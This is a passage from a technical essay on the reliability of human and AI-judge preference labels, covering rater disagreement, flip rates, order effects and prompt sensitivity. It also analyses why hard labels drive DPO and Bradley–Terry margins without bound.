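Ties also affect agreement rates. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), people compared 120 pairs of answers and could call a tie. Among the five raters whose labels the study kept, 63% of the disagreements were between a rater who called a tie and one who picked an answer. When both raters picked an answer, they agreed well, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.68. Kappa is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. If chance agreement is 50%, a kappa of 0.68 means that raters agreed about 84% of the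 time.

The same raters can look consistent or inconsistent depending on how researchers handle ties. *Style Over Substance* (2023) reports that an AI judge's agreement with people fell from about 80% to about 60% when the calculation included ties and inconsistent votes. Forcing a choice only hides indifference, because a rater who would have called a tie has to pick one of the two.

### Why people disagree

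An agreement rate doesn't show whether people disagree because they have different tastes, make mistakes or have no settled view. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined this question using the individual labels from MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They counted a pair as diverging if raters disagreed about which response was better and at least one rater had more than a slight preference. For HelpSteer2, they inferred each rater's preference from the difference between the scores the rater gave the two responses.

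By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2 were diverging. Raters had strong preferences on both sides in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. Weighted kappa, a version of kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Both values are well above chance but far from unanimity.

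The original public version of HelpSteer2 showed less disagreement than there was among its raters, because its makers had removed the samples on which raters disagreed most. It also contained only average scores, and the individual annotations came out later, as Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) note in *Position*. The makers of HH removed a different kind of doubtful label, the weakest preferences. In both cases, the published data looked more certain than the judgments behind them.

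Zhang and colleagues then read samples of the diverging pairs and assigned one or more likely causes to each. They cited differences in length most often, for 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. They cited underspecified prompts for 20% and 22%, and errors in a response for 14% and 24%. One MultiPref prompt, for example, asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two responses have 356 and 53 words.

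Zhang and colleagues conclude from this evidence that most disagreement comes from individual preferences, not from mistakes by the raters. But the evidence doesn't show that these preferences are stable, because the researchers inferred the causes by looking at the responses, without asking the raters for their reasons or showing them the pairs again. If two responses differ in length by 300 words, raters might disagree because of fixed tastes or because of their mood that day, like the waverers in the basil example.

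As in that example, adding more raters can't answer the question. Halpern and colleagues note that even if we knew the exact preference probability of every pair, infinitely many mixtures of individual preferences could have produced those probabilities.

### Asking the same person again

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes one of the few direct tests of repeatability. In the study, 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair drew on stored personal information about the participant and the other did not. Three days later, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

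They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68.0%. They repeated their choice in 34 of the 46 cases (73.9%) where they had originally called the response "much better", and in 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had called it "slightly better". By the same arithmetic as before, a repeatability of 68% could mean that a person has an 80% chance of picking their usual favorite on each pair, or that they have a fixed preference on 36% of pairs and guess on the rest.

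The participants had good reason to care about these comparisons because the questions were their own, and the study had selected pairs whose answers differed substantially. Lack of interest and near-identical answers are therefore poor explanations for the changes of mind.

Complete reversals were probably less common than 32%, however, because the scale had an "about the same" option and the study counted a repeat as consistent only if the person preferred the same response both times. Someone who moved from "A slightly better" to "about the same" would count as inconsistent without ever having preferred B. Random answers on this scale would match less than half the time.

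The sample is also only 75 comparisons, so the margin of error is more than ten points, and wider still because each person contributed several comparisons. The gap between "much" and "slightly" is in the expected direction but could easily be due to chance. If the gap is real, dropping weak preferences, as in HH, keeps the more repeatable labels.

Suppose 68% repeatability and 63% agreement applied to the same people and the same pairs. Two people would then disagree on 37% of pairs, and one person would disagree with their own earlier answer on 32%. Most of the apparent difference between people would be variation within each person. The two figures come from different people, tasks and scales, so this may not be true of any real dataset. Still, the interpretation of disagreement depends heavily on repeatability, and most datasets have no measure of it.

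People comparing texts can label the same pair consistently even when they disagree with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged how similar two responses were, then saw some of the pairs again after a long delay with the order reversed. Each rater's answers were highly stable, but different raters agreed much less, especially about similarity of meaning. These raters were judging similarity, though, which is different from choosing a favorite.

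### Preferences made up on the spot

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that some labels don't record a preference. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions on which they had no opinion. In a 1964 study of political attitudes, for example, some respondents answered the same question almost at random when asked again months later. Ghafouri and colleagues call such answers non-attitudes and distinguish them from constructed preferences, which a person forms on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind, and from measurement artifacts, such as labels from someone who misread the task. The remaining labels record genuine preferences, which should stay much the same over time and under different wordings.

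The paper's evidence comes partly from PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot responses on a scale up to 100. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another person was shown the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model twice, and rated it 87 and then 54. The paper calls the first case a non-attitude, because there is so little to judge, and the second a constructed preference, because the rater could see the answer as either balanced or evasive.

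Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 such cases, all with identical prompts and responses, as 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, four measurement artifacts and one genuine but unsettled preference. These proportions don't describe PRISM as a whole, because every case was selected for having ratings at least 15 points apart. In a wider set of 683 cases where the same person rated identical or nearly identical items, 136 (about 20%) had ratings that far apart. The classification also depends partly on content, so the finding that all inconsistent ratings of greetings were non-attitudes follows largely from the definition.

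A person's ratings can change while their choice between two responses stays the same. Someone might rate A at 80 and B at 60 one day, then 60 and 40 the next, and prefer A both times. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. They are mainly concerned about ambiguous questions and questions of value.

Interpreting a preference probability requires knowing why the person's choices vary. If a person picks A 75% of the time because different legitimate considerations come to mind, it can be reasonable, according to the paper, to train on this as a weak preference. If the person has no preference and chooses based on the order of the responses, the labels could show the same 75% without reflecting the quality of the responses. Swapping the order would distinguish these cases, because a person who really prefers a response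 should still favor it in its new position.

Asking raters the same question again doesn't show whether they interpret it the same way. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Each could give the same label every time, and their disagreement would look like a difference in taste even though they were answering different questions. Clearer instructions might remove this disagreement. Dai and colleagues found higher agreement when they separated helpfulness from safety, which fits this explanation but would also fit people weighing the two qualities differently.

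Inconsistent raters may also push the results in one direction. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The scale may explain part of this relationship. A person who rates nearly everything between 90 and 100 will seem very consistent, because two scores in that range can't differ by 15 points. The result is a reason not to assume that errors cancel out, but it doesn't show that the more consistent raters were right.

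When errors do cancel, averages can be much more stable than individual labels. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which collected human preferences about where advertisements appear in chatbot responses, repeatedly split its preference labels into random halves and estimated the average preferences from each. The reliability of these estimates was 0.975 when the advertisements had a label and 0.966 when they didn't, where 1 means the halves match perfectly. Individual raters may still change their minds, because this stability comes from averaging many judgments. In a dataset like HH, each pair has only one judgment, so any averaging has to be across different pairs.

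## How consistently AI judges label the same pair

Researchers have measured the repeatability of AI judges more thoroughly than that of people because it is much easier to repeat a question with an AI judge. A language model has no memory of its last verdict, and fifty more runs on the same pair cost little.

An AI judge's verdict on a pair can change because the software samples different words, the responses appear in the other order, the instructions are worded differently, or a different model does the judging. When the model and its input stay the same, only sampling can change the verdict, apart from small numerical differences between runs. A judge can therefore give the same verdict every time it sees the same input and still reverse its choice when the responses switch places.

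### Running the same judge again

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare 29 pairs of responses 50 times each. The judges could answer A, B or tie. They ran at the default temperature of 1. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token. For each pair, Yagubyan calculated the flip rate, the share of runs in which the judge's verdict differed from its most common one. If a judge picks A 43 times and B seven times, the flip rate is 14%.

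| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mean flip rate | 13.3% | 13.9% |
| Median flip rate | 4% | 6% |
| Highest flip rate | 46% | 56% |
| Pairs with a flip rate above 20% | 8 of 29 | 8 of 29 |
| Mean flip rate at temperature zero | 2.8% | 7.9% |

Few pairs are close to the overall mean of 13.6%. In the question-by-question results, GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict all 50 times on 11 pairs, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on 14. (The paper's summary gives lower counts, 8 and 10.) Most of the flips came from a minority of pairs on which the judge was close to guessing. Running each pair 50 times can show whether a judge is equally uncertain about every pair or certain about some and near chance on others, which an agreement rate can't show. These two judges are much closer to the second pattern.

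The flip rate of 56% is possible only because the judge had three options. Its most common verdict on that pair was a tie, which it gave in 44% of runs.

Based on each pair's flip rate, two random runs of either judge would give the same verdict about 82% of the time. The figure for people was 68%, but it came from different material and a different scale.

Yagubyan chose pairs of responses that were close in quality. When the judges scored the responses separately, the two sides averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. Flip rates should be lower in a dataset like UltraFeedback, where a pair may contain one response from a weak open model and one from GPT-4. Even among Yagubyan's close pairs, both judges had flip rates below 5% on knowledge and role-play questions.

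The 13.6% flip rate can include the effect of response order as well as sampling, because Yagubyan also randomized the order of the responses across the 50 runs. A judge that always picked the response shown first would never flip if the order were fixed, but it would have a flip rate near 50% in this design. Mixing two orders can raise the expected flip rate above the average of the rates within each order, but can't lower it. The 13.6% is therefore roughly an upper limit on the flip rate from sampling alone for these pairs.

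The design also makes the paper's finding on position hard to interpret. Yagubyan reports that GPT-4o-mini favored the first response, labeled A, on 21 of the 29 pairs. But A is also the label for the response GPT-4o-mini wrote, while GPT-4o wrote B. If the order was random, a majority for A over 50 runs would reflect a preference for GPT-4o-mini's responses, perhaps because the judge favors its own writing, rather than for the first position. Yagubyan acknowledges that self-preference could explain part of the result.

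At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, so sampling should not cause flips. Yagubyan ran each pair ten times at this setting, and some labels still flipped. The paper attributes these flips to numerical differences in how OpenAI's servers process the same request. The order of the two responses may also have caused flips, since the paper doesn't state whether it stayed fixed in these runs. GPT-4.1-mini had a flip rate of 50% on one pair, about what a judge that chose by position alone would produce if the order varied.

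In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimate the effect of sampling more cleanly by giving a judge 800 pairs, 20 times each, with identical input every time. They estimate that a single verdict matches the judge's most common verdict on that pair at least 97% of the time, a flip rate of 3% or less. They don't name the judge, so the estimate may not apply to other judges.

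### Swapping the order

The main part of the same study is SAGE, a test of judges that needs no human labels. It has 650 questions with six answers each, which gives 15 pairs per question. In the easy version, the six answers come from models of very different ability. In the hard version, one model, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash, wrote all six. Each judge compares every pair twice, once in each order. Feng and colleagues count a pair as inconsistent if the two verdicts don't match, including when a win becomes a tie.

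| Judge | Inconsistent pairs, easy | Inconsistent pairs, hard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 22.1% | 57.3% |

Gemini-2.5-Pro was the most consistent of the 13 general-purpose models in the main comparison. All 13 date from 2025 or earlier, and newer judges may be more consistent, but the gap in consistency between easy and hard pairs appeared in every model.

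Sampling can also make the two verdicts differ, but it seems to explain little of the inconsistency. Feng and colleagues ran two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models at five temperatures from 0.1, which leaves little randomness, to 0.9. On hard pairs, the smaller model's inconsistency stayed between 37.8% and 37.9%, and the larger model's between 40.5% and 41.5%. The rerun experiment also suggests that sampling has a small effect. If each verdict has a 3% chance of departing from the judge's usual answer, sampling can account for conflicts in at most about 6% of pairs.

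If a judge ignored the order of the responses, its verdicts in the two orders would conflict at most two thirds of the time, and it would reach that limit only by choosing A, B and tie at random with equal probability. In a preliminary test on 1,120 pairs, Llama3-8B-Instruct was inconsistent on 76.2%, a rate that only sensitivity to order can produce.

Order effects are a deterministic kind of inconsistency. On the basil question, a judge might pick whichever answer comes first, whether it is the two-sentence one or the page-long one. Every rerun in the same order would then return the same label. A developer who reran each pair in only one order would find almost no variation, even though redrawing the order at random would reverse about half the labels on such pairs.

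Apart from these conflicts, the judges' preferences fit a ranking quite well. For each question, Feng and colleagues calculated how many of the 30 verdicts would have to change for all of them to fit a single ranking, with ties allowed. The average for Gemini-2.5-Pro on hard pairs was 4.08. Resolving the conflicts between the two orders takes at least 3.75 of those changes, because 25% of the 15 pairs are inconsistent and each needs one change. Cycles therefore add only about a third of a change per question.

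Feng and colleagues suspect that judges apply different criteria to different pairs of answers to the same question. They had the judge write one set of criteria per question and use it for every pair, which reduced inconsistency by 16.1%. This supports the explanation, but most of the inconsistency remained.

They also gave 50 of the questions to 20 graduate students, with different people judging the two orders of each pair. The students' verdicts conflicted on 14.5% of easy pairs and 33.2% of hard ones. These figures include ordinary disagreement between people, so they don't measure human sensitivity to order. Still, on hard pairs, ten of the 13 models contradicted themselves more often than the students disagreed with one another.

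### Rewording the instructions

In *PROMPT LOTTERY IN LLM-AS-A-JUDGE*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) took existing judge prompts and had a language model rephrase each one four ways. In one case, the model rephrased a question about whether a response is understandable as whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". Five judge models then applied all five versions of each prompt to the same items at a temperature just above zero.

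Agreement between the prompt versions was only fair. Fleiss' kappa, a form of kappa for more than two raters, averaged 0.40 in the detailed results, although the text also gives 0.24. When the judges ran the same prompt five times, kappa was 0.89. The effect of changing the prompt depended on the task. Kappa was 0.69 for checking whether an answer followed from the evidence supplied, but 0.26 for rating the quality of a dialogue.

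With an unchanged prompt and a temperature of 0.7, kappa fell to 0.39, so in these tasks sampling changed the labels about as much as rewording did. Temperature hardly mattered in the SAGE results, and the difference probably comes from the judges' tasks. In the rephrasing study, judges rated single responses, often on scales up to 5 or 10, so a change from 8 to 7 counted as disagreement even if it wouldn't alter a choice between two responses. SAGE also reports the overall rate of order conflicts, which can stay the same while individual verdicts change.

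Ten human annotators rated items under the same rephrased instructions and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.80. But Krippendorff's alpha, a related statistic that is usually close to Fleiss' kappa, was only 0.63 for the same ratings, so the gap between people and AI judges may be smaller than it appears from the kappa alone.

Some of the variation may also be legitimate, because rephrasing a prompt can change what it asks. When Subasic and colleagues asked people whether two versions of a prompt required the same task, the average rating was 76 out of 100. A response can be understandable without being clear, for example, so a careful judge could answer differently when asked about clarity instead of understandability. But no version was obviously correct. In the three datasets with human ratings, the best rephrasing improved the correlation with those ratings by at most 0.02.

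There is less evidence on pairwise verdicts. Yagubyan tried a second prompt on ten of the questions, with 20 runs per judge and prompt, and the majority verdict changed in five of 20 cases. The second prompt also told the judge to think step by step, so it changed more than the wording. On a close pair, the majority of 20 runs can also change by chance.

A developer normally uses one prompt to label a whole dataset, so the effect of the prompt's wording never shows up as inconsistency between rows.

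### Changing the judge

Yagubyan's two judges had the same majority verdict on 22 of the 29 pairs, or 76%. In three of the seven disagreements, GPT-4.1-mini called a tie and GPT-4o-mini picked a winner. In the other four, the judges picked opposite winners. On one of these pairs, GPT-4o-mini chose A in all 50 runs, while GPT-4.1-mini chose B in 45 of 50. More runs would make each judge's answer look more certain but wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

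Agreement can be much higher. In *TaP*, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) compared the preferences of six larger models, including GPT-4, on 300 pairs of Chinese-language answers. Any two models agreed on about 90% to 96% of the pairs.

Jin and colleagues' procedure favored agreement in two ways. They drew answers from 65 models, ranging from very small to very large, and selected dissimilar answers for each prompt. They also had each judge score every pair in both orders and averaged the scores, which removes much of the effect of position. Agreement between judges, like flip rates, depends as much on the pairs as on the judges.

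### Reading the probability from the model

Researchers can also estimate a judge's preference probability without running it many times. A language model assigns a probability to every next token, and when the next token is the verdict, that probability is how often sampling would produce that verdict. This method provides the strongest evidence that AI labels are nearly deterministic.

Furuta and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, used it with PaLM 2-L, a large Google model. They gave the model a prompt, two responses and a closing line such as "The more preferable output is:", then read the probabilities of the tokens "(1)" and "(2)". With $P_1$ and $P_2$ for these two probabilities, the soft label for the first response is

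$$\hat{p} = \frac{P_1}{P_1 + P_2}.$$

If the model gives "(1)" a probability of 0.60 and "(2)" a probability of 0.02, the label is $0.60/0.62 \approx 0.97$. The formula ignores the remaining 0.38, which belongs to other tokens. Furuta and colleagues then swapped the responses, repeated the calculation and averaged the two labels for each response.

PaLM 2-L's labels replaced the human labels in popular preference datasets, including Reddit TL;DR and Anthropic's HH data. The resulting soft labels were concentrated between 0.95 and 1.0.

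Averaging over both orders makes this result stronger. A judge that always chose the first response with full confidence would produce an average label of $(1+0)/2 = 0.5$. An average of 0.95 or more requires a label of at least 0.9 in each order, so position can't have decided the verdict on those pairs. If the software sampled the verdict token at temperature 1 and picked the order at random, the flip rate on such a pair would be 5% or less.

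For many of these pairs, PaLM 2-L's labels may be close to deterministic under both sampling and changes in response order. But this near-certainty is specific to this judge and these pairs, and the same judge's labels were much less certain on other pairs. Furuta and colleagues paired good responses from the datasets with new ones from PaLM 2-L to get a wider range of soft labels for training, and many of the resulting labels fell between 0.7 and 0.9.

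The token probability may also leave out some of the judge's randomness. The labeling prompts for TL;DR and the helpfulness data required a rationale before the verdict. Once the judge has written a rationale favoring one response, it will almost certainly pick that response, so most of the randomness is in which rationale it writes.

Suppose that 80% of a judge's rationales on the basil question favor the short answer, and that the verdict follows the rationale with probability 0.99. The judge's overall probability of preferring the short answer is $0.8 \times 0.99 + 0.2 \times 0.01 \approx 0.79$. But sampling one rationale and reading the next-token probability for that answer gives either 0.99 or 0.01. If a separate rationale is sampled for each order of the answers, the two rationales would favor the same answer 68% of the time, and in those cases the averaged label would be 0.99 for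 that answer.

Even an exact probability would describe only how often PaLM 2-L prefers a response when given that prompt. Researchers would have to check its calibration (how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies) before treating it as the share of people who prefer that response.

The available human data suggest that the match is poor. If people preferred one response with probability at least 0.95 on every pair, two of them would agree at least $0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 90.5\%$ of the time. Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed 63% of the time on HH, and the average majority share for TL;DR was 84%. Neither figure comes from exactly the pairs that PaLM 2-L labeled, but the gaps are large. Furuta and colleagues put the usual agreement between people and language models at around 80–85%, which is lower than a calibrated judge with labels above 0.95 would achieve.

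### Repeatable labels that people reject

More consistent judges also tend to be more accurate. Across the 13 models in SAGE, Feng and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.80 between order inconsistency and errors on LLMBar, a benchmark with human-checked answers. The correlation with errors on another benchmark, RewardBench2, was 0.89. More capable models are probably both more consistent and more accurate. But a comparison between models doesn't show that a stable label from any one of them is right, and different judges can make the same mistakes.

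In the *TaP* comparison, AI judges agreed with one another on at least about 90% of pairs, while three PhD students agreed with one another on 77% to 80%. Agreement between a student and an AI judge ranged from 74% to 90%. AI judges may agree so often because they have learned similar preferences from similar data. They may also be less noisy than individual people, particularly when their judgments are averaged over both orders of the two responses. In either case, labels from a panel of AI judges would look closer to unanimous than labels from a panel of people.

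Cui and colleagues compared GPT-4 with people on 400 pairs, 100 from UltraFeedback and 300 from three other test sets. Three students judged each pair as a win, a tie or a loss. On average, GPT-4 agreed with a single student 59.7% of the time, while the students agreed with one another 54.7% to 58.1% of the time. Cui and colleagues put chance agreement at 33% because there were three possible answers, so these rates aren't comparable with those from forced choices between two responses.

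GPT-4 agreed with the majority of the three students 68.6% of the time. Each student agreed with the majority of the other three judges (the other two students and GPT-4) less often, between 60.3% and 63.3% of the time.

That is a good argument for using GPT-4's labels, but not for treating them as certain. Even if GPT-4 gave the same verdict on every run, a student would still disagree with it on about 40% of the pairs. Some of this disagreement comes from noise in the students' own answers, and a majority vote of three is also noisy. The disagreement rate on UltraFeedback itself is unknown because the published rates combine all four sources.

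Some of GPT-4's minority verdicts appear to have been wrong. On the comparison's reasoning tasks, which included coding, mathematics and logic, GPT-4 gave one of the tested models more losses and fewer ties than the students did. Cui and colleagues then had an expert determine the correct answers. Scored by correctness, the model had 42.1% wins, 26.3% ties and 31.6% losses, close to the students' verdicts. These percentages would fit a sample as small as 19 pairs, so they can't establish how often GPT-4 makes such errors. But if GPT-4 repeats an error on every run, a majority vote over repeated runs won't correct the label.

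## What fitting does with labels that never vary

In training data, a pair with a single label looks the same as a pair on which every rater agrees. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a larger reward margin always fits either pair better, and this also weakens the KL penalty.

### Why the margin has no best value

Suppose that a share $q$ of the recorded labels for a pair favor response A, and let $m$ be A's reward minus B's. The average loss per label and its slope are

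$$\ell(m) = -q\log\sigma(m) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-m), \qquad \frac{d\ell}{dm} = \sigma(m) - q.$$

The loss is lowest where $\sigma(m) = q$, which means $m = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$. For $q = 0.8$ this gives a margin of 1.39. For $q = 1$ the loss's slope is $\sigma(m) - 1$, which is negative at every finite margin, so a larger margin always fits better, though by less and less. The loss is 0.22 at a margin of 1.39, 0.01 at 4.6 and 0.001 at 6.9, and it never reaches zero.

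Statisticians call this problem separation when it occurs in logistic regression. Suppose a reward model scores a response with a weighted sum of its features, such as its length and number of factual errors. If some set of weights scores the chosen response higher in every pair, doubling those weights doubles the difference in scores and lowers the loss on every pair, so no finite weights minimize the loss. If every set of weights gets some pairs wrong, the loss on those pairs usually keeps the weights finite.

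Separation requires only a model flexible enough to fit every recorded label, so it can occur even when the population of raters is not unanimous. Binarized datasets make such a fit easier because no two rows give opposite labels to the same pair of responses.

### How the KL penalty loses its hold

Let $\rho_{\text{ref}}$ be the probability of the rejected response divided by that of the chosen one under the reference policy, and let $\rho^*$ be the same ratio under the policy that maximizes the KL-penalized objective. For a given reward,

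$$\rho^* = \rho_{\text{ref}}\,e^{-m/\beta}.$$

Azar and colleagues apply this to a pair with a preference probability of 1. The margin goes to infinity, the right-hand side goes to zero, and the rejected response ends up with probability zero whatever the value of $\beta$. A larger $\beta$ requires a larger margin for the same effect, but here the margin grows without limit.

The penalty fails because it is bounded while the reward isn't. Putting all the probability on one response $y$ makes the penalty $\beta\log(1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$. If the reference policy gives two responses probability one half each, the divergence can't exceed $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, so for any fixed $\beta$, a large enough reward margin outweighs the penalty.

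Azar and colleagues also tested three possible responses with one label per pair: A over B, B over C and A over C. After 18,000 training steps, DPO put essentially all the probability on A at every coefficient they tried. Their proposed fix, IPO, replaces the logistic loss with a squared loss that has a finite target margin.

They intended another experiment to show that DPO removes any response that never wins. But the dataset they print for it contains only the preferences A over B and B over A, and C appears in no comparison. On those data the DPO loss has a finite minimum and doesn't depend on C, so the printed dataset is probably not the one they used. Their general point still holds for a response that loses its only comparison, as every rejected response does in a binarized dataset with one pair per prompt.

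Giving one rejected text a probability of zero would do little harm by itself. If the reference policy generates that exact text once in a million samples, removing it and rescaling everything else produces a KL divergence of about one millionth. The damage comes from generalization, because when a neural network lowers the probability of one text, it also changes the probabilities of many others.

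The small-sample case matters most in practice. If a pair has a single label and the true preference probability is 0.8, the estimate is either 1 or 0. One time in five it is 0, and the fitted policy then gives zero probability to the response that most raters prefer. A model that pools evidence across similar pairs may recover some of the missing uncertainty, but Azar and colleagues treat each pair separately.

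### One pair under DPO

To represent a given preference probability, a DPO policy has to change the log-ratio of the chosen response to the rejected one by $m/\beta$ nats (units of the natural logarithm). The table gives these changes for $\beta = 0.1$.

| Preference probability | Reward margin | Change in log-ratio (nats) | Relative shift per token over 200 tokens | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
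| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 13.9 | 7% | 0.2 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 46 | 26% | 0.01 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 69 | 41% | 0.001 |
| 1 | unbounded | unbounded | unbounded | approaches 0 |

If eight in ten raters prefer the short basil answer, the correct change is 13.9 nats. With one hard label, DPO keeps raising the preference past that point. The last column shows the factor that scales each update, which *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* gives as 1 minus the policy's current preference probability. When that probability reaches 0.8, the factor is still 40% of its initial value.

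The push fades quickly after that. Suppose plain gradient descent adjusts only this log-ratio, starting from zero. After training time $t$ (steps multiplied by learning rate), the margin satisfies

$$e^m + m - 1 = \beta^2 t.$$

Reaching 0.99 then takes about 23 times as long as reaching 0.8, and reaching 0.999 takes about 229 times as long. The optimum is infinitely far away, and a training run of ordinary length may not get far towards it. Most real runs use variants of the Adam optimizer, which rescales updates by the recent size of the gradients. This can offset much of the slowdown once the model fits most pairs well.

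The formula also shows that $\beta$ still has some effect in a finite run, but much less than its role in the objective suggests. If training stops when a policy with $\beta = 0.1$ has reached 0.8, the same amount of training with $\beta = 1$ gives a log-ratio of 6.1 nats instead of 13.9. With a fixed reward margin of 1.39, the tenfold increase in $\beta$ would have cut the log-ratio tenfold, to 1.4 nats. Fisch and colleagues likewise note that $\beta$ can slow the drift but can't change its endpoint.

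### Why a separate reward model may do better

A reward model trained on the same hard labels has the same unbounded optimum. Azar and colleagues argue that in practice regularization keeps the reward model underfitted and far from that optimum. Its rewards therefore stay finite, and the KL penalty in the next stage works as intended. For example, a reward margin of 3 changes the log-ratio by 30 nats at $\beta = 0.1$ and by 3 nats at $\beta = 1$. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

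This is plausible, but their experiments compare DPO only with IPO, not with a separately trained reward model. They also prove that if the Bradley–Terry loss has a finite minimum, DPO and two-stage training have the same optimal policy, even when the preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model. Any advantage from underfitting therefore depends on when each method stops. If the second stage reaches its optimum, a reward model trained to a margin of 4.6 leads to the same 46 nats as a DPO policy trained to that margin.

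Fisch and colleagues add that any reward model with real-valued outputs gives every preference a probability strictly between 0 and 1. So does any language model with finite weights, so this property alone doesn't distinguish the two methods. The difference is that the reward model's outputs are fixed before policy training begins, which gives the policy a finite target.

*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) reports that a separately fitted preference model came closer to the true preference probabilities than the model implied by a DPO policy, and was more accurate on newly generated responses. This is consistent with the underfitting explanation, but a separate model could also do better because it doesn't have to generate text with the same weights.

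Fisch and colleagues tested the benefit for the policy more directly. They relabeled summary pairs with a reward model, trained a second reward model on those labels, and then trained policies to match that second model's finite margins. These policies beat DPO when length was made a misleading cue in the training pairs, but performed similarly to DPO without that bias. So hard labels alone did not make DPO clearly worse, at least after they had tried values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 100 and used validation data to choose among the trained policies.

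### What keeps DPO finite in practice

Developers can also underfit a DPO policy, most simply by stopping training early, which Azar and colleagues acknowledge as an additional form of regularization. But the same stopping time applies to every pair. In a simplified model, Fisch and colleagues found that the chosen response loses probability fastest when it closely resembles the rejected one. Stopping early enough to limit this loss may leave the policy undertrained on pairs with very different responses.

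Training for a single epoch (one pass over the data) updates the policy on each label only once, but it doesn't necessarily prevent separation. Tunstall and colleagues trained Zephyr on binarized UltraFeedback with $\beta = 0.1$, and after one epoch the model ranked every training pair as labeled. Independent reward models give the opposite ranking for about a quarter of UltraFeedback's pairs, so the perfect accuracy suggests that the model had memorized many debatable labels.

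The memorization did not hurt Zephyr's chat scores. Its best version had three epochs of DPO after one epoch of supervised training on example conversations. When the supervised stage ran longer than one epoch, further DPO training made the model worse. GPT-4 supplied the training labels and also graded both chat benchmarks, so a policy that overfitted GPT-4's preferences could still score well. Perfect accuracy also doesn't show how large the margins are, since margins of 0.01 and 10 both count as correct.

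Weight decay, which shrinks a model's weights slightly at every step, guarantees a finite optimum in simple models. If the margin is itself the only weight and the penalty is $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}m^2$, a one-sided label gives a margin of 3.4 (a probability of 0.97) for $\lambda = 0.01$ and 1.6 (a probability of 0.84) for $\lambda = 0.1$. But a finite margin can still be inaccurate, because its size depends on the penalty. A pair with a true probability of 0.8 would get the same margin as a pair with a true probability of 1 if each had one label.

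In a large language model, weight decay probably does much less. It pulls the weights towards zero rather than towards the reference policy. Zephyr was trained without weight decay, but with its peak learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$ and about 5,700 steps over three epochs, even a decay coefficient of 0.1 would have shrunk the weights by at most 0.03%. The small learning rate and limited number of steps are much more likely to have kept Zephyr's log-ratios from growing large.

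### Both responses can become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024) point out in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* that multiplying the probabilities of both responses by the same factor leaves the loss unchanged. Suppose training raises the log-probability of the chosen response by 5 nats and lowers that of the rejected one by 8.9. The margin is 1.39 at $\beta = 0.1$. Lowering the chosen response by 20 nats and the rejected one by 33.9 gives the same margin and loss, although the policy is now far less likely to write the chosen response.

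The lost probability has to go to other responses, and the pair doesn't determine which ones. Fisch and colleagues consider the case where every response has its own parameter and no response appears in more than one pair. They prove that any policy reaches the lowest possible DPO loss if it gives every rejected response zero probability and every chosen response a probability above zero. Such a policy may put almost all its probability on responses that aren't in the data.

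Their simplified model, which draws each word independently and ignores order, shows how this could happen. Suppose the chosen answer is "put basil in water" and the rejected one is "put basil in fridge". The shared words cancel in the loss, so training raises the probability of "water" and lowers that of "fridge". The chosen answer may become more likely at first, but as "water" takes probability from the other words, the model ends up writing "water water water water". Real language models take context into account, so the example illustrates the mechanism but doesn't predict their behavior.

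Two-stage training has a safeguard that doesn't depend on underfitting. Its KL penalty is applied to text the policy generates, so it penalizes drift towards strange responses. DPO never samples from the policy, so it lacks this safeguard. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that a DPO policy can meet the paper's assumption about how well it fits the rewards and still have an arbitrarily large KL divergence from the reference policy (measured on the reference policy's responses).

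Experiments on the HH data support this explanation. *Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tracked a DPO policy as it moved away from the reference policy. Its accuracy at ranking held-out preference pairs kept rising, while the win rate of the responses it wrote against the reference policy's peaked and then fell. If DPO had only been memorizing noisy labels, held-out accuracy should have fallen too.

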